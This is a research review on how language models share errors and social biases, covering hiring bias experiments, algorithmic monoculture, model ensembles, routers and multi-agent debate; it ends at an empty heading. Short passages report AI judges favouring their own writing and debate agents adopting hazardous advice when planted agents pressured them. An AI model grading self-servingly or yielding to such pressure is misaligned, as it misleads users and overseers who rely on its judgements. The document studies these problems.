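If three classifiers each get 20% of people wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.8% of people. H is the actual rate divided by this expected rate, so if all three are wrong about 2.4% of people, H is 3. Training the classifiers on the same people generally raised H but left their error rates almost unchanged, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference. In a few comparisons, it left H unchanged or lowered it. The effect was mainly on individuals, and H stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared racial groups.

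Building classifiers on the same pretrained model had mixed effects on how uniform their outcomes were. With text, classifiers that left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a final layer produced more uniform outcomes than fully fine-tuned ones. With photographs of faces, classifiers that used no pretrained model produced the most uniform outcomes. The researchers suspect that these classifiers all learned the quirks of the same small set of photographs, and that broad pretraining would have made this less likely.

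Similar training methods can make models look alike on a test even if their underlying associations differ. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compared 30 models from four families. On ambiguous BBQ questions, two of twelve base models had an average bias score within one point of zero, and seven did after instruction tuning. The researchers attribute the change mainly to tuned models answering "unknown" more often. On a second test, which offered a choice between two people but no "unknown" option, the tuned models still leaned towards stereotypes. Some differences between the families also remained, such as Gemma's greater tendency to refuse.

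### Making the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, so two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. In fact, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer an average of about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

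Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy made a bigger difference. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13.5 points, to 74%. Picking the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce a group that makes many of the same mistakes, which limits how much combining them can help. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but such close agreement is hard to explain without some connection.

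Shared training is only one possible reason why models agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most, because such mistakes would make up a larger share of their few errors.

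The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to estimate its error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. But part of that correlation comes from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the correlation would be 0.5 even between models whose own errors were unrelated.

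### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The researchers say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the models may share data sources or have been trained on model-written text.

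Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs from the same model in one of the original tests. The shared request therefore doesn't explain all of the similarity, at least within a single model.

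Counting how often the same idea appears gives clearer evidence that models share a preference. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Among answers from 43 of the models in the original project, 90.2% did. People might favour rivers too, since the comparison is ancient, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from paid volunteers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

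An overused metaphor does little harm, but the same concentration matters if models asked for an engineer usually describe a man. A prompt can bring out less common answers. Across twelve topics, asking for startling imagery without clichés lowered the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify.

### Ten models choosing whom to interview

The most direct evidence on shared social bias comes from a hiring experiment in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). The experiment tested ten openly available models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

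Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers built ten cases for each of 76 occupations, sampling job titles, skills and degrees from real vacancies and career profiles. They then made eight versions of one applicant in each case, changing the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman and the graduation year to suggest an age under 36 or over 44. The other applicant stayed the same. Every model judged each version 20 times, ten with the altered applicant listed first and ten with the altered applicant second, for a total of 121,600 choices per model version. An applicant's callback rate is the share of the 20 choices that applicant won.

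The post-trained models mostly favoured Black, female and younger applicants. All ten preferred younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Eight significantly favoured women, by up to 10 points, and five significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 5 points. The other differences by race and gender were close to zero. The results for race fit those of Gao and colleagues.

Post-training changed the age bias more consistently than the others. On average, it lowered older applicants' callback rate by a further 3.6 points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age bias to a 10-point penalty for older applicants. The average shift towards Black applicants was 1.5 points, but it came almost entirely from Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3, whose base versions had favoured White applicants by about 7 points.

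The graduation year may signal more than age. The older and younger versions of an applicant had the same job title and skills, so a model might infer that the older one had advanced more slowly. But real résumés also reveal age through dates, and an older applicant loses the interview whether the model penalizes age or slower career progress.

### How much of the agreement is bias

Bone and colleagues measured models' agreement about applicants in general separately from their agreement about demographic traits. To measure general agreement, they averaged each model's callback rates over the eight versions of a case, then checked whether two models had high and low averages on the same cases. To measure agreement about demographic traits, they checked whether two models' callback rates rose and fell together across the eight versions. After post-training, the average correlation between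 models rose by 0.377 for general agreement and by 0.092 for agreement about demographic traits.

Much of the added agreement probably reflects better judgement of qualifications. The table shows how much of the variation in callback rates is explained by the applicant's fit for the vacancy and by demographic traits. It also shows how often at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant in most of their trials, which the researchers call systemic exclusion.

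| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by fit with the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Rejected by at least nine of ten models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest rejection rate among the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest rejection rate among the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

"Fit" here means that the applicant's job title, degree and skills were worded like the vacancy. If the models all favoured similar wording, that would therefore count as good judgement too. The general correlation may also contain some demographic bias, because the unaltered rival had an age and a name. If all the models favour younger applicants, their choices will agree more often when the rival is much older or younger. This effect is probably small, because demographic traits explain little of the variation.

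If ten models each decided by an independent coin toss, at least nine would reject the same applicant in only about 1% of cases, so even the base models agreed more than chance would predict. Part of the later rise occurs because some base models hardly used the information they were given. The base versions of Granite 4 and Moonlight showed no detectable response to an applicant's fit with the vacancy. A model that always chose the first applicant would give both applicants a callback rate of exactly 50%, which never counts as a rejection. With two such models among the ten, even a very weak applicant could avoid exclusion.

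After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The eight versions of each case differed only in demographic traits, so qualifications cannot explain this difference. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from nearly 3:1 to less than 2:1 because exclusion rose for every group.

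The exclusion rates depend heavily on the experiment's design. When the researchers had models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rose from under 1% for every group of applicants before post-training to between 47% and 55% afterwards. The age bias again grew, and older applicants again fared worse. The 17.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people real employers would exclude. It also comes from ten models judging applicants for the same vacancy, whereas a rejected applicant can usually apply for a different job.

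Supervised fine-tuning may contribute to the age bias, although the experiment cannot identify which shared factor caused it. In OLMo 3, whose training stages are published, the penalty for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.3 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest improvement in how well the model matched applicants to vacancies. If other developers fine-tune on similar example answers, their models could acquire the same bias, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish this.

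### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended it to systems that are similar but not identical, for instance because they share training data.

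Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. If the two recruiters judge independently, one firm or the other hires this person 82.5% of the time.

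Now a vendor offers both firms an algorithm that ranks the outstanding applicant first, second or third with probabilities of 53%, 29% and 18%. Each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they share a single ranking, and the outstanding applicant is hired only if ranked first or second, which happens 82% of the time. This is slightly worse than the result without the algorithm, because the second firm no longer adds an independent opinion.

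Human employers disagree more, including in how much they discriminate. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, reanalysed the data and found that applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as if every employer had decided independently.

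The same team found a different pattern among 3.4 million real applicants to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Its algorithms are not language models, and score people on how they play computer games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Some employers used the same algorithm, but different algorithms also repeatedly rejected the same people. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

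Even when employers use different language models, their hiring decisions may vary less than those of human employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm instead chose its top quarter using a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

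### Whether more people lose out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that such figures show a real harm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The simulated firms and the ten models in the hiring experiment did not have to fill a post, so they could all reject the same person, and their exclusion rates do not predict unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using one algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group than using many, but they describe other assumptions under which using many is riskier.

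Their argument about the number of jobs does not remove the concern about age. Even if the number of people without a job stays at ten, a penalty that all the firms apply makes older applicants more likely to be among them. If only some firms applied it, the others could hire the applicants it undervalued. A firm that switches suppliers protects older applicants only if the new model lacks the penalty, and all ten post-trained models in Bone and colleagues' experiment had it.

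## Combining the answers of different models

Models biased in the same direction may still differ in the strength of that bias and in their other errors, so a group of different models could be less biased than a typical member. The most detailed test of this idea used news headlines and compared groups of models with groups of people.

### The headline experiment

The headlines come from an earlier study of people, *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected real headlines that contrast two groups, such as one reporting that men were more likely than women to feel better off than a year before, and made a false version of each by swapping the groups. This gave them 240 headlines about gender, ethnicity or age, half real and half altered. Each of 200 people rated 48 headlines on a five-step scale for how likely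 they were to be real, and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 ("very unlikely") to 1 ("very likely").

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, gave the same headlines to 18 models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these models date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. Each prompt included four example headlines with their correct answers, and the temperature was zero. For headlines about ethnicity, the bias score is

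bias = average rating of good news for White people − average rating of good news for Black people

The researchers calculated this score separately for genuine and altered headlines. A score of 0.25 means a difference of one full step on the rating scale. On genuine headlines, all 18 models had positive scores, from 0.06 to 0.33, and the difference was statistically significant for 17 of them. The average for people was 0.17.

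Swapping the groups in a genuine headline makes it false, so the genuine good news for White people and for Black people describes different events, with about 20 headlines for each group. A rater could get a positive score just by knowing that White Americans do better on many US statistics. That knowledge doesn't help tell genuine headlines from false ones on this test, because good news for either group is genuine exactly half the time.

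People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. Someone who finds a headline likely should find its swapped version unlikely, but people often believed both versions of a headline about age and doubted both versions of a headline about ethnicity. The models were more consistent, and six of them showed no such effect.

### How often the models fail together

To measure how often raters make the same mistakes, Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic, which compares two raters:

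Q = (N₁₁ · N₀₀ − N₁₀ · N₀₁) / (N₁₁ · N₀₀ + N₁₀ · N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of headlines that both raters judge correctly, and N₀₀ is the number that both get wrong. N₁₀ and N₀₁ are the numbers of headlines that only one of them judges correctly. Q is 0 when the two raters' errors are independent. It approaches 1 when they fail on the same headlines and −1 when they fail on different ones.

In the experiment, Q averaged 0.387 between people, 0.855 between models, and 0.548 for mixed groups. Suppose two raters each judge 60 of 100 headlines correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 16 headlines. If both are wrong on 21, Q is about 0.41, close to the average between people, and when one rater is wrong, the other is wrong too about half the time. If both are wrong on 29, Q is about 0.84, close to the average between models, and the other is wrong too nearly three quarters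 of the time.

The low figure for people probably overstates how much useful variety they bring. They judged only 55% of the headlines correctly, and a person who answers at random has an average Q of zero with everyone else. So some of the disagreement between people is probably noise, which cannot offset a bias the group shares.

### What a simple average changes

When Abels and Lenaerts averaged the ratings of eight randomly chosen models, accuracy rose from 61% for a typical model to 65.2%. Their combined bias towards White people in genuine headlines was 0.24, the same as the mean of the 18 models' separate scores. The bias score is the difference between two average ratings, so a group's score is always the mean of its members' scores. No model was biased in the opposite direction to offset the others.

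The greater variety among people did not change this. Averaging eight people's ratings raised accuracy from 55% to 61.1% and left the bias at 0.17. Groups that mixed people with randomly chosen models fell in between, with 64.1% accuracy and a bias of 0.21.

Averaging the models' ratings did not make gender bias larger, but it probably made it steadier. In altered headlines, the models tended to rate good news for women as more likely than good news for men. The 18 models' separate scores average 0.11 in favour of women, and the group's score is the same. The difference was significant in only a minority of the models but was significant in the average of eight, probably because averaging removed noise that had hidden the bias in many of the 16 models that favoured women. Abels and Lenaerts conclude that simple averaging reinforces biases. Even if a bias is no larger, it can do more harm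 when it is steadier and the option with the higher rating is always chosen.

The accuracy of randomly chosen groups levelled off at about four models. Adding models in order of their scores on the MMLU exam, from highest to lowest, made the groups less accurate, because each new model resembled the earlier ones but was weaker. The eight models with the highest exam scores reached 65.4% accuracy together, while GPT-4o alone reached 72.1%.

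Tests of accuracy on other tasks gave similar results. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every group, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95% of groups on an exam covering many subjects, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require facts from several documents. Voting still protects users who don't know in advance which model is best from picking a poor one.

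Choosing models because they disagree is not an easy remedy either. One of the five measures of variety that Kim studied rose almost in step with the fall in the group's average accuracy (a correlation of 0.99 on the exam), so selecting for it would mostly select weak models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was not meaningfully better than its best member at judging how sentences relate to one another. By the variance formula for combining models, nine models are equivalent to only two independent ones if the errors of any two correlate at about 0.44. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, notes that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on a question that all the models get wrong.

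### Biases that differ between models

Mixing models can cancel a bias that differs between them. For example, language models that grade text tend to favour their own writing, so the graders in a mixed panel favour different texts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites work by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of smaller models showed less self-preference than a single grader and agreed better with people.

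Different models often share the same social biases. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. All nine models showed this pattern, so combining their recommendations would preserve it.

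Whether combining models reduces bias in judging hate speech depends on whom a comment targets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measured how readily models call a comment hateful, relative to what the comment and the model's general strictness would predict. Most models did so more readily than expected when the comment targeted Jewish people. When it targeted Black people, the more capable models generally did so less readily than expected, and the less capable ones more readily. A panel of strong and weak models might therefore be more balanced on comments targeting Black people than a panel of only the strongest, but mixing models would do little to stop the panel from over-rating comments targeting Jewish people as hateful, since most models share that tendency.

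A mix of models can also cancel one bias and leave another. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and White names by 2.12. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points and Black names by 1.04. If an employer sent each applicant to one of the two at random, the gender gap would shrink to 0.10 points in favour of women, but White names would keep an advantage of 0.54 points. Of the twelve later models tested for gender bias, ten significantly favoured women and none significantly favoured men, so a panel of only these models would cancel little of the gender bias.

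### Weights learned from correct answers

A weighted average can reduce a bias that all the members share, because it can give more influence to those who have less of it. To find the weights, software needs cases with known answers. In the headline experiment, it compared each rater's ratings with the truth and looked for the weights that made the combined rating most accurate:

combined rating = Σ_m w_m,c · p_m

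Here p_m is the rating by group member m, and w_m,c is that member's weight for topic c, which is gender, ethnicity or age. The simplest version uses the same weights for all three topics. An ExpertiseTree, an earlier method by Abels, Lenaerts and others, learns separate weights for a topic where this improves the result. A member who judges headlines about age well but headlines about ethnicity badly can then have a large weight for age and a small one for ethnicity.

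The table compares these methods with a simple average for groups of eight models. The researchers always tested the weights on headlines that were not used to learn them. "Selected" models are those with the highest MMLU scores, and "bias" is the score for genuine headlines about ethnicity.

| Group | Simple average: accuracy | Bias | Same weights for all topics: accuracy | Bias | ExpertiseTree: accuracy | Bias |
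|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 65.2% | 0.24 | 70.3% | 0.14 | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Selected models | 65.4% | 0.24 | 73.8% | 0.15 | 75.2% | 0.11 |
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 67.1% | 0.12 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Random models and people | 64.1% | 0.21 | 70.4% | 0.11 | 77.7% | 0.05 |
| Selected models and people | 67.8% | 0.23 | 77.2% | 0.13 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

For randomly chosen models, learning from known answers reduced the bias from 0.24 to 0.14, and using separate weights for each topic did not reduce it further. In groups that included people, the separate weights helped a lot. This fits the earlier study, in which people's accuracy depended on the topic. Abels and colleagues found that men were less accurate than women on headlines about gender, and people over 35 were less accurate than younger people on headlines about age. An ExpertiseTree can use such differences, but the models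 may have had fewer of them.

With an ExpertiseTree, the biases in groups of people and in mixed groups were no longer statistically significant, but some biases in groups of models were significant. With only about 20 headlines on each side, a test can easily miss a small bias.

The weights reduced bias even though the software set them only to improve accuracy. On this test the two goals largely coincide, since a perfect judge would rate every genuine headline 1 and so show no bias. Abels and Lenaerts tested only one set of headlines, and the method may work less well where accuracy and fairness are harder to define.

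The main practical obstacle is obtaining known answers. The method may not need many. When Abels and colleagues simulated groups of 36 people who learned the truth after each decision, the ExpertiseTree began to outperform the best individual after 24 headlines. Fact-checkers can find out whether a headline was real, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If the employer used past hiring decisions as the correct answers, the software would give the most weight to the models that best imitate past recruiters, including their prejudices.

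### Choosing models for each question

Another approach is to pick the models separately for every question. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 50 openly available models on 6,930 ambiguous BBQ questions and recorded whether each model answered "unknown", followed the stereotype or went against it. They used these records to train a router, a model that chooses which other models should answer. The router, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, reads a question and gives each candidate a probability, and the top one, three, five or seven models then answer. The candidates have numbers instead of names so that the router cannot favour a familiar name such as Llama.

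Overall, the models the router chose had answered "unknown" in 94% of cases, compared with 47% for randomly chosen models. The router did less well on two categories that the researchers left out of its training, but still did much better than chance. For sexual orientation, for example, 78% of its choices had answered "unknown", compared with 39% of random choices.

The chosen models can answer alone or vote. They can also answer in sequence, debate, or report to a coordinator, and in these three methods they read one another's answers. The table shows the bias scores for voting, averaged over eight BBQ categories, on a scale where 1 means every answer follows the stereotype.

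| Who votes | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen models | 0.23 | 0.21 | – |
| The router's first choice, used for every vote | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| Different models chosen by the router | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

A single model picked at random scored roughly 0.3 and the router's first choice roughly 0.2, so choosing the model well helped even without a vote. Using several models instead of the first choice alone lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.02, and seven models did no better than five. For race, the router's first choice alone scored 0.17. A vote among three of its choices scored slightly better, at 0.15, but votes among five and seven scored worse, at 0.29 and 0.27.

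However, these scores are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. On questions about sexual orientation, no model scored above 0.071 when the researchers tested each one separately, yet they report a score of 0.26 for a randomly chosen model. Choosing models at random should give about the average of their individual scores. The router's success rate doesn't fit these scores either. If the models it chooses answer "unknown" 94% of the time, their score cannot exceed 0.06.

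The two sets of scores must come from different conditions, so the size of the gain over a single model is uncertain. In the separate tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored no higher than 0.058 in any of the eight categories, and its score was well below the five-model vote's in each. Using that one small model for every question might have worked better than the vote, and it would have taken much less compute.

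Du and colleagues also tested only ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is always right. A router that learns to pick models that answer "unknown" may favor models that give this answer even when the text contains the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that such replies can be unhelpful in real use, and that they did not test whether their system stays accurate.

### Which ingredient helps

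The best-supported way to reduce the bias of a mixed group is to use information about the right answers. In the headline experiment, the software learned from this information which raters to trust. The router also depends on it, because its training rewarded choosing models that gave the correct answer, "unknown". Variety did little by itself but made this information more useful, because weights can favour a less biased member only if the group has one. Selecting models by general ability did not change the bias of a simple average. A simple average of randomly chosen models gained little accuracy beyond four members, but an ExpertiseTree continued to benefit from more.

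Anyone with enough known answers to learn weights can also use them to look for a single good model, which is cheaper to run than a group. In the headline experiment, no single model was good enough on both accuracy and bias. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 72.1%, but had a bias of 0.24 on genuine headlines about ethnicity. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest bias, 0.06, but an accuracy of only 65.0%. The weighted groups of selected models and people did better than both, with an accuracy of 81.3% and a bias of 0.04.

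## Letting models discuss before they answer

In multi-agent debate, several model instances, called agents, read one another's answers and revise their own before a final answer is chosen, whereas a simple vote or weighted average combines answers that the models wrote separately. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023 to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. In the first round, each agent answers the question alone. In each later round, it receives the others' latest answers, often with their reasons, and is prompted to update its own. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the agents agree, the final answer comes from a vote or from one chosen agent.

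Suppose three agents answer the BBQ question about which organiser of the book club was forgetful. Two name the 78-year-old and one answers "unknown". A majority vote would select the 78-year-old. In a debate, the other two may change their answers after reading the third agent's argument that the text gives no clue. But the third agent may instead switch to the majority answer. Answers given after agents have read one another's responses are not independent, so Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply to them, and three matching answers may be no stronger evidence than one.

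### A model of conformity

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) describes this process with an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1, and the group's average score changes from round to round:

m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

- m(t) is the average score in round t. It is +1 if all the agents choose the first option and 0 if they split evenly.
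- J is conformity, or how strongly the group's average influences each agent.
- h is an agent's own preference for the first option, which could be a stereotyped answer.
- β is the inverse of the noise. If the noise comes from sampling at temperature τ, β is 1/τ.

The tanh function comes from the same kind of formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If x stands for β(J·m + h), an agent chooses the first option with probability e^x / (e^x + e^−x). The average score is twice this probability minus one, which equals tanh(x).

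When βh = 0.1, an agent that ignored the others would choose the first option 55% of the time. If the group starts evenly split (m = 0) and conformity is weak (βJ = 0.5), the average m rises to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.17 over the first three rounds and settles near 0.2, a split of 60 to 40. With the same slight preference but strong conformity (βJ = 1.5), it rises to 0.10, 0.24, 0.44, 0.64 and 0.78 over the first five rounds and settles near 0.9, a split of 95 to 5.

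The threshold is βJ = 1. When x is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so each round multiplies a small imbalance by about βJ. An accidental imbalance therefore fades below the threshold and grows above it until nearly all agents agree. Debates usually involve only three to ten agents, and in groups that small the shift between these outcomes is gradual as βJ increases.

A strongly conforming group can also settle on the option its members like less. With βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1, this happens if the average starts below about −0.2. If six agents each have a 55% chance of choosing the first option, about a quarter of groups will start with at most two agents choosing it, which puts the average below that threshold. The debate then tends to make a chance majority permanent, so repeating it can produce confident agreement on opposite answers.

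In Okawa's version for debates, the total influence on an agent also grows with the number of other agents whose answers it reads. The equation therefore predicts more biased agreement in larger and more closely connected groups, and at lower temperatures.

### Testing the model

Okawa first ran seven-round debates on two realistic tasks. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended how to invest $10,000. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one written by each of those two models. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investment advice concentrated on US assets, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. At temperatures of 0.8 and above, the initial biases had less effect.

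Unlike those two tasks, one of the controlled experiments involved social groups. Agents chose whether a woman or a man, such as Jane or John, would take on duties like coordinating a security detail or arranging food. Llama 405B's debates again quickly reached near-complete agreement at low temperatures, as the equation predicted.

Low temperature can produce agreement even without discussion. With J = 0, the 55% preference in the example becomes 88% at a temperature of 0.1. Growth in bias after the first round is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final level of agreement. Okawa estimated each model's conformity from how its answers changed between rounds. In the gender task, the estimates were positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models, which suggests that low temperature explains much of the GPT groups' agreement.

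Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa varied the strength of an artificial preference in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of identical models and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. For the two realistic tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models, which also reduced bias and improved performance. However, the investment results cover only about five weeks of returns, which is too short to show which portfolios were better.

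### The first exchange

Other kinds of bias also grow mostly when agents first read one another's answers. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied panels that compare two pieces of text. A judge gives a verdict, a critic responds, and the judge can revise the verdict over three rounds. The researchers tested four biases, none of which concerns social groups: favouring a text because of its position, favouring longer text, following a stated majority, and changing the verdict when asked to reason first.

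They measured each bias by changing the prompt and counting how many verdicts stayed the same. In one pairing, swapping the order of the texts left 77.2% of verdicts unchanged before the debate, 62.1% after one round and 64.2% after three. Some of this drop may be noise, because more random verdicts would also lower the score. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. Panels did better when a final judge read several independent verdicts before writing its own.

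Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, use "social bias" to mean deference to a majority, an authority or a confident speaker. In their debates about hazardous advice, three of the four models adopted the advice every time when the researchers instructed three of the five agents to argue for it, and never in neutral debates. This result measures vulnerability to pressure rather than how often ordinary debates go wrong. Unsafe answers fell to at most 2% when the final judge committed to an answer before reading the discussion and then saw a transcript without names or titles. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) also proposes hiding the agents' identities, so that they neither defer to others nor favour their own earlier answers because of who wrote them.

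### Debates about stereotypes

Okawa's gender task uses material from Angana Borah and Rada Mihalcea, who found in 2024 that interaction between models can amplify gender bias. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Nguyen, Luo and colleagues tested a wider range of stereotypes. They gave groups of four agents questions from BBQ and two other bias tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, all rewritten so that "unknown" was the right answer. Some agents had no social identity, while others played members of the social groups in the question or of unrelated ones.

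The score was the share of discussions that ended without a single stereotyped answer. For GPT-4.1-mini on BBQ, the results were as follows.

| Agents' identities | Baseline | Cooperation | Debate | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Unrelated groups | 91.7% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| Groups in the question | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |

Debate scored below the baseline for all three models the researchers tested this way, on all three tests and with every kind of identity. But a discussion fails if even one of its four agents gives a stereotyped answer. If the baseline describes a single agent, four agents that never communicated would score between about 75% and 93.1% in the first row, depending on how often they failed on the same questions. A debate score of 92.8% falls within that range, so it would not be a sign that debate did harm.

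Comparing the same agents before and after they talked avoids this problem. When agents were assigned the identities of groups in the question, the number of stereotyped answers more than doubled in cooperative discussions and debates between GPT agents, and more than tripled in competitive discussions between Qwen2.5-7B agents. New stereotyped answers appeared and spread mostly in the first exchange. However, the assigned identities and a competitive prompt caused much of the increase, and a user who asks several copies of a model to discuss a question doesn't have to use either.

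The number of connections between agents also affected scores, as Okawa's equation predicts. When five cooperating agents played the social groups in the question, Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.7% if every agent read every other agent's answers and 83.9% if the agents formed a chain.

### Two models correcting each other

Discussion can also reduce stereotyped answers. Owens, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework*, selected 5,305 ambiguous BBQ questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. They compared GPT-4 alone with a pair of models that exchanged answers for up to three rounds. When GPT-4 discussed the questions directly with Llama 3 70B, the bias score fell from 0.217 to 0.132 for age and from 0.196 to 0.062 for religion, and it did not rise in any of the nine categories. A 2024 version by Owens and colleagues also reports accuracy, which rose from 86.5% to 99.4%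 for gender but only from 75.4% to 79.1% for age.

Llama's answers helped GPT-4 correct 104 of its 106 initial errors about gender, but only 109 of 259 about age and 11 of 31 about religion. GPT-4 may have repeated the remaining errors because both models share the same stereotypes, or because Llama's answers included no convincing reason to change.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. GPT-4 alone had to reply with a single letter, while the models in the discussion also had to explain their choice and could answer more than once. When GPT-4 discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, the bias score moved closer to zero in eight of the nine categories, even though the researchers had chosen the questions because GPT-3.5 failed on them. GPT-3.5 may have answered some correctly on a second attempt, but the result also suggests that explaining and reconsidering account for part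 of the gain. A fairer baseline would let GPT-4 explain and revise its answer without a partner.

### One model with several personas

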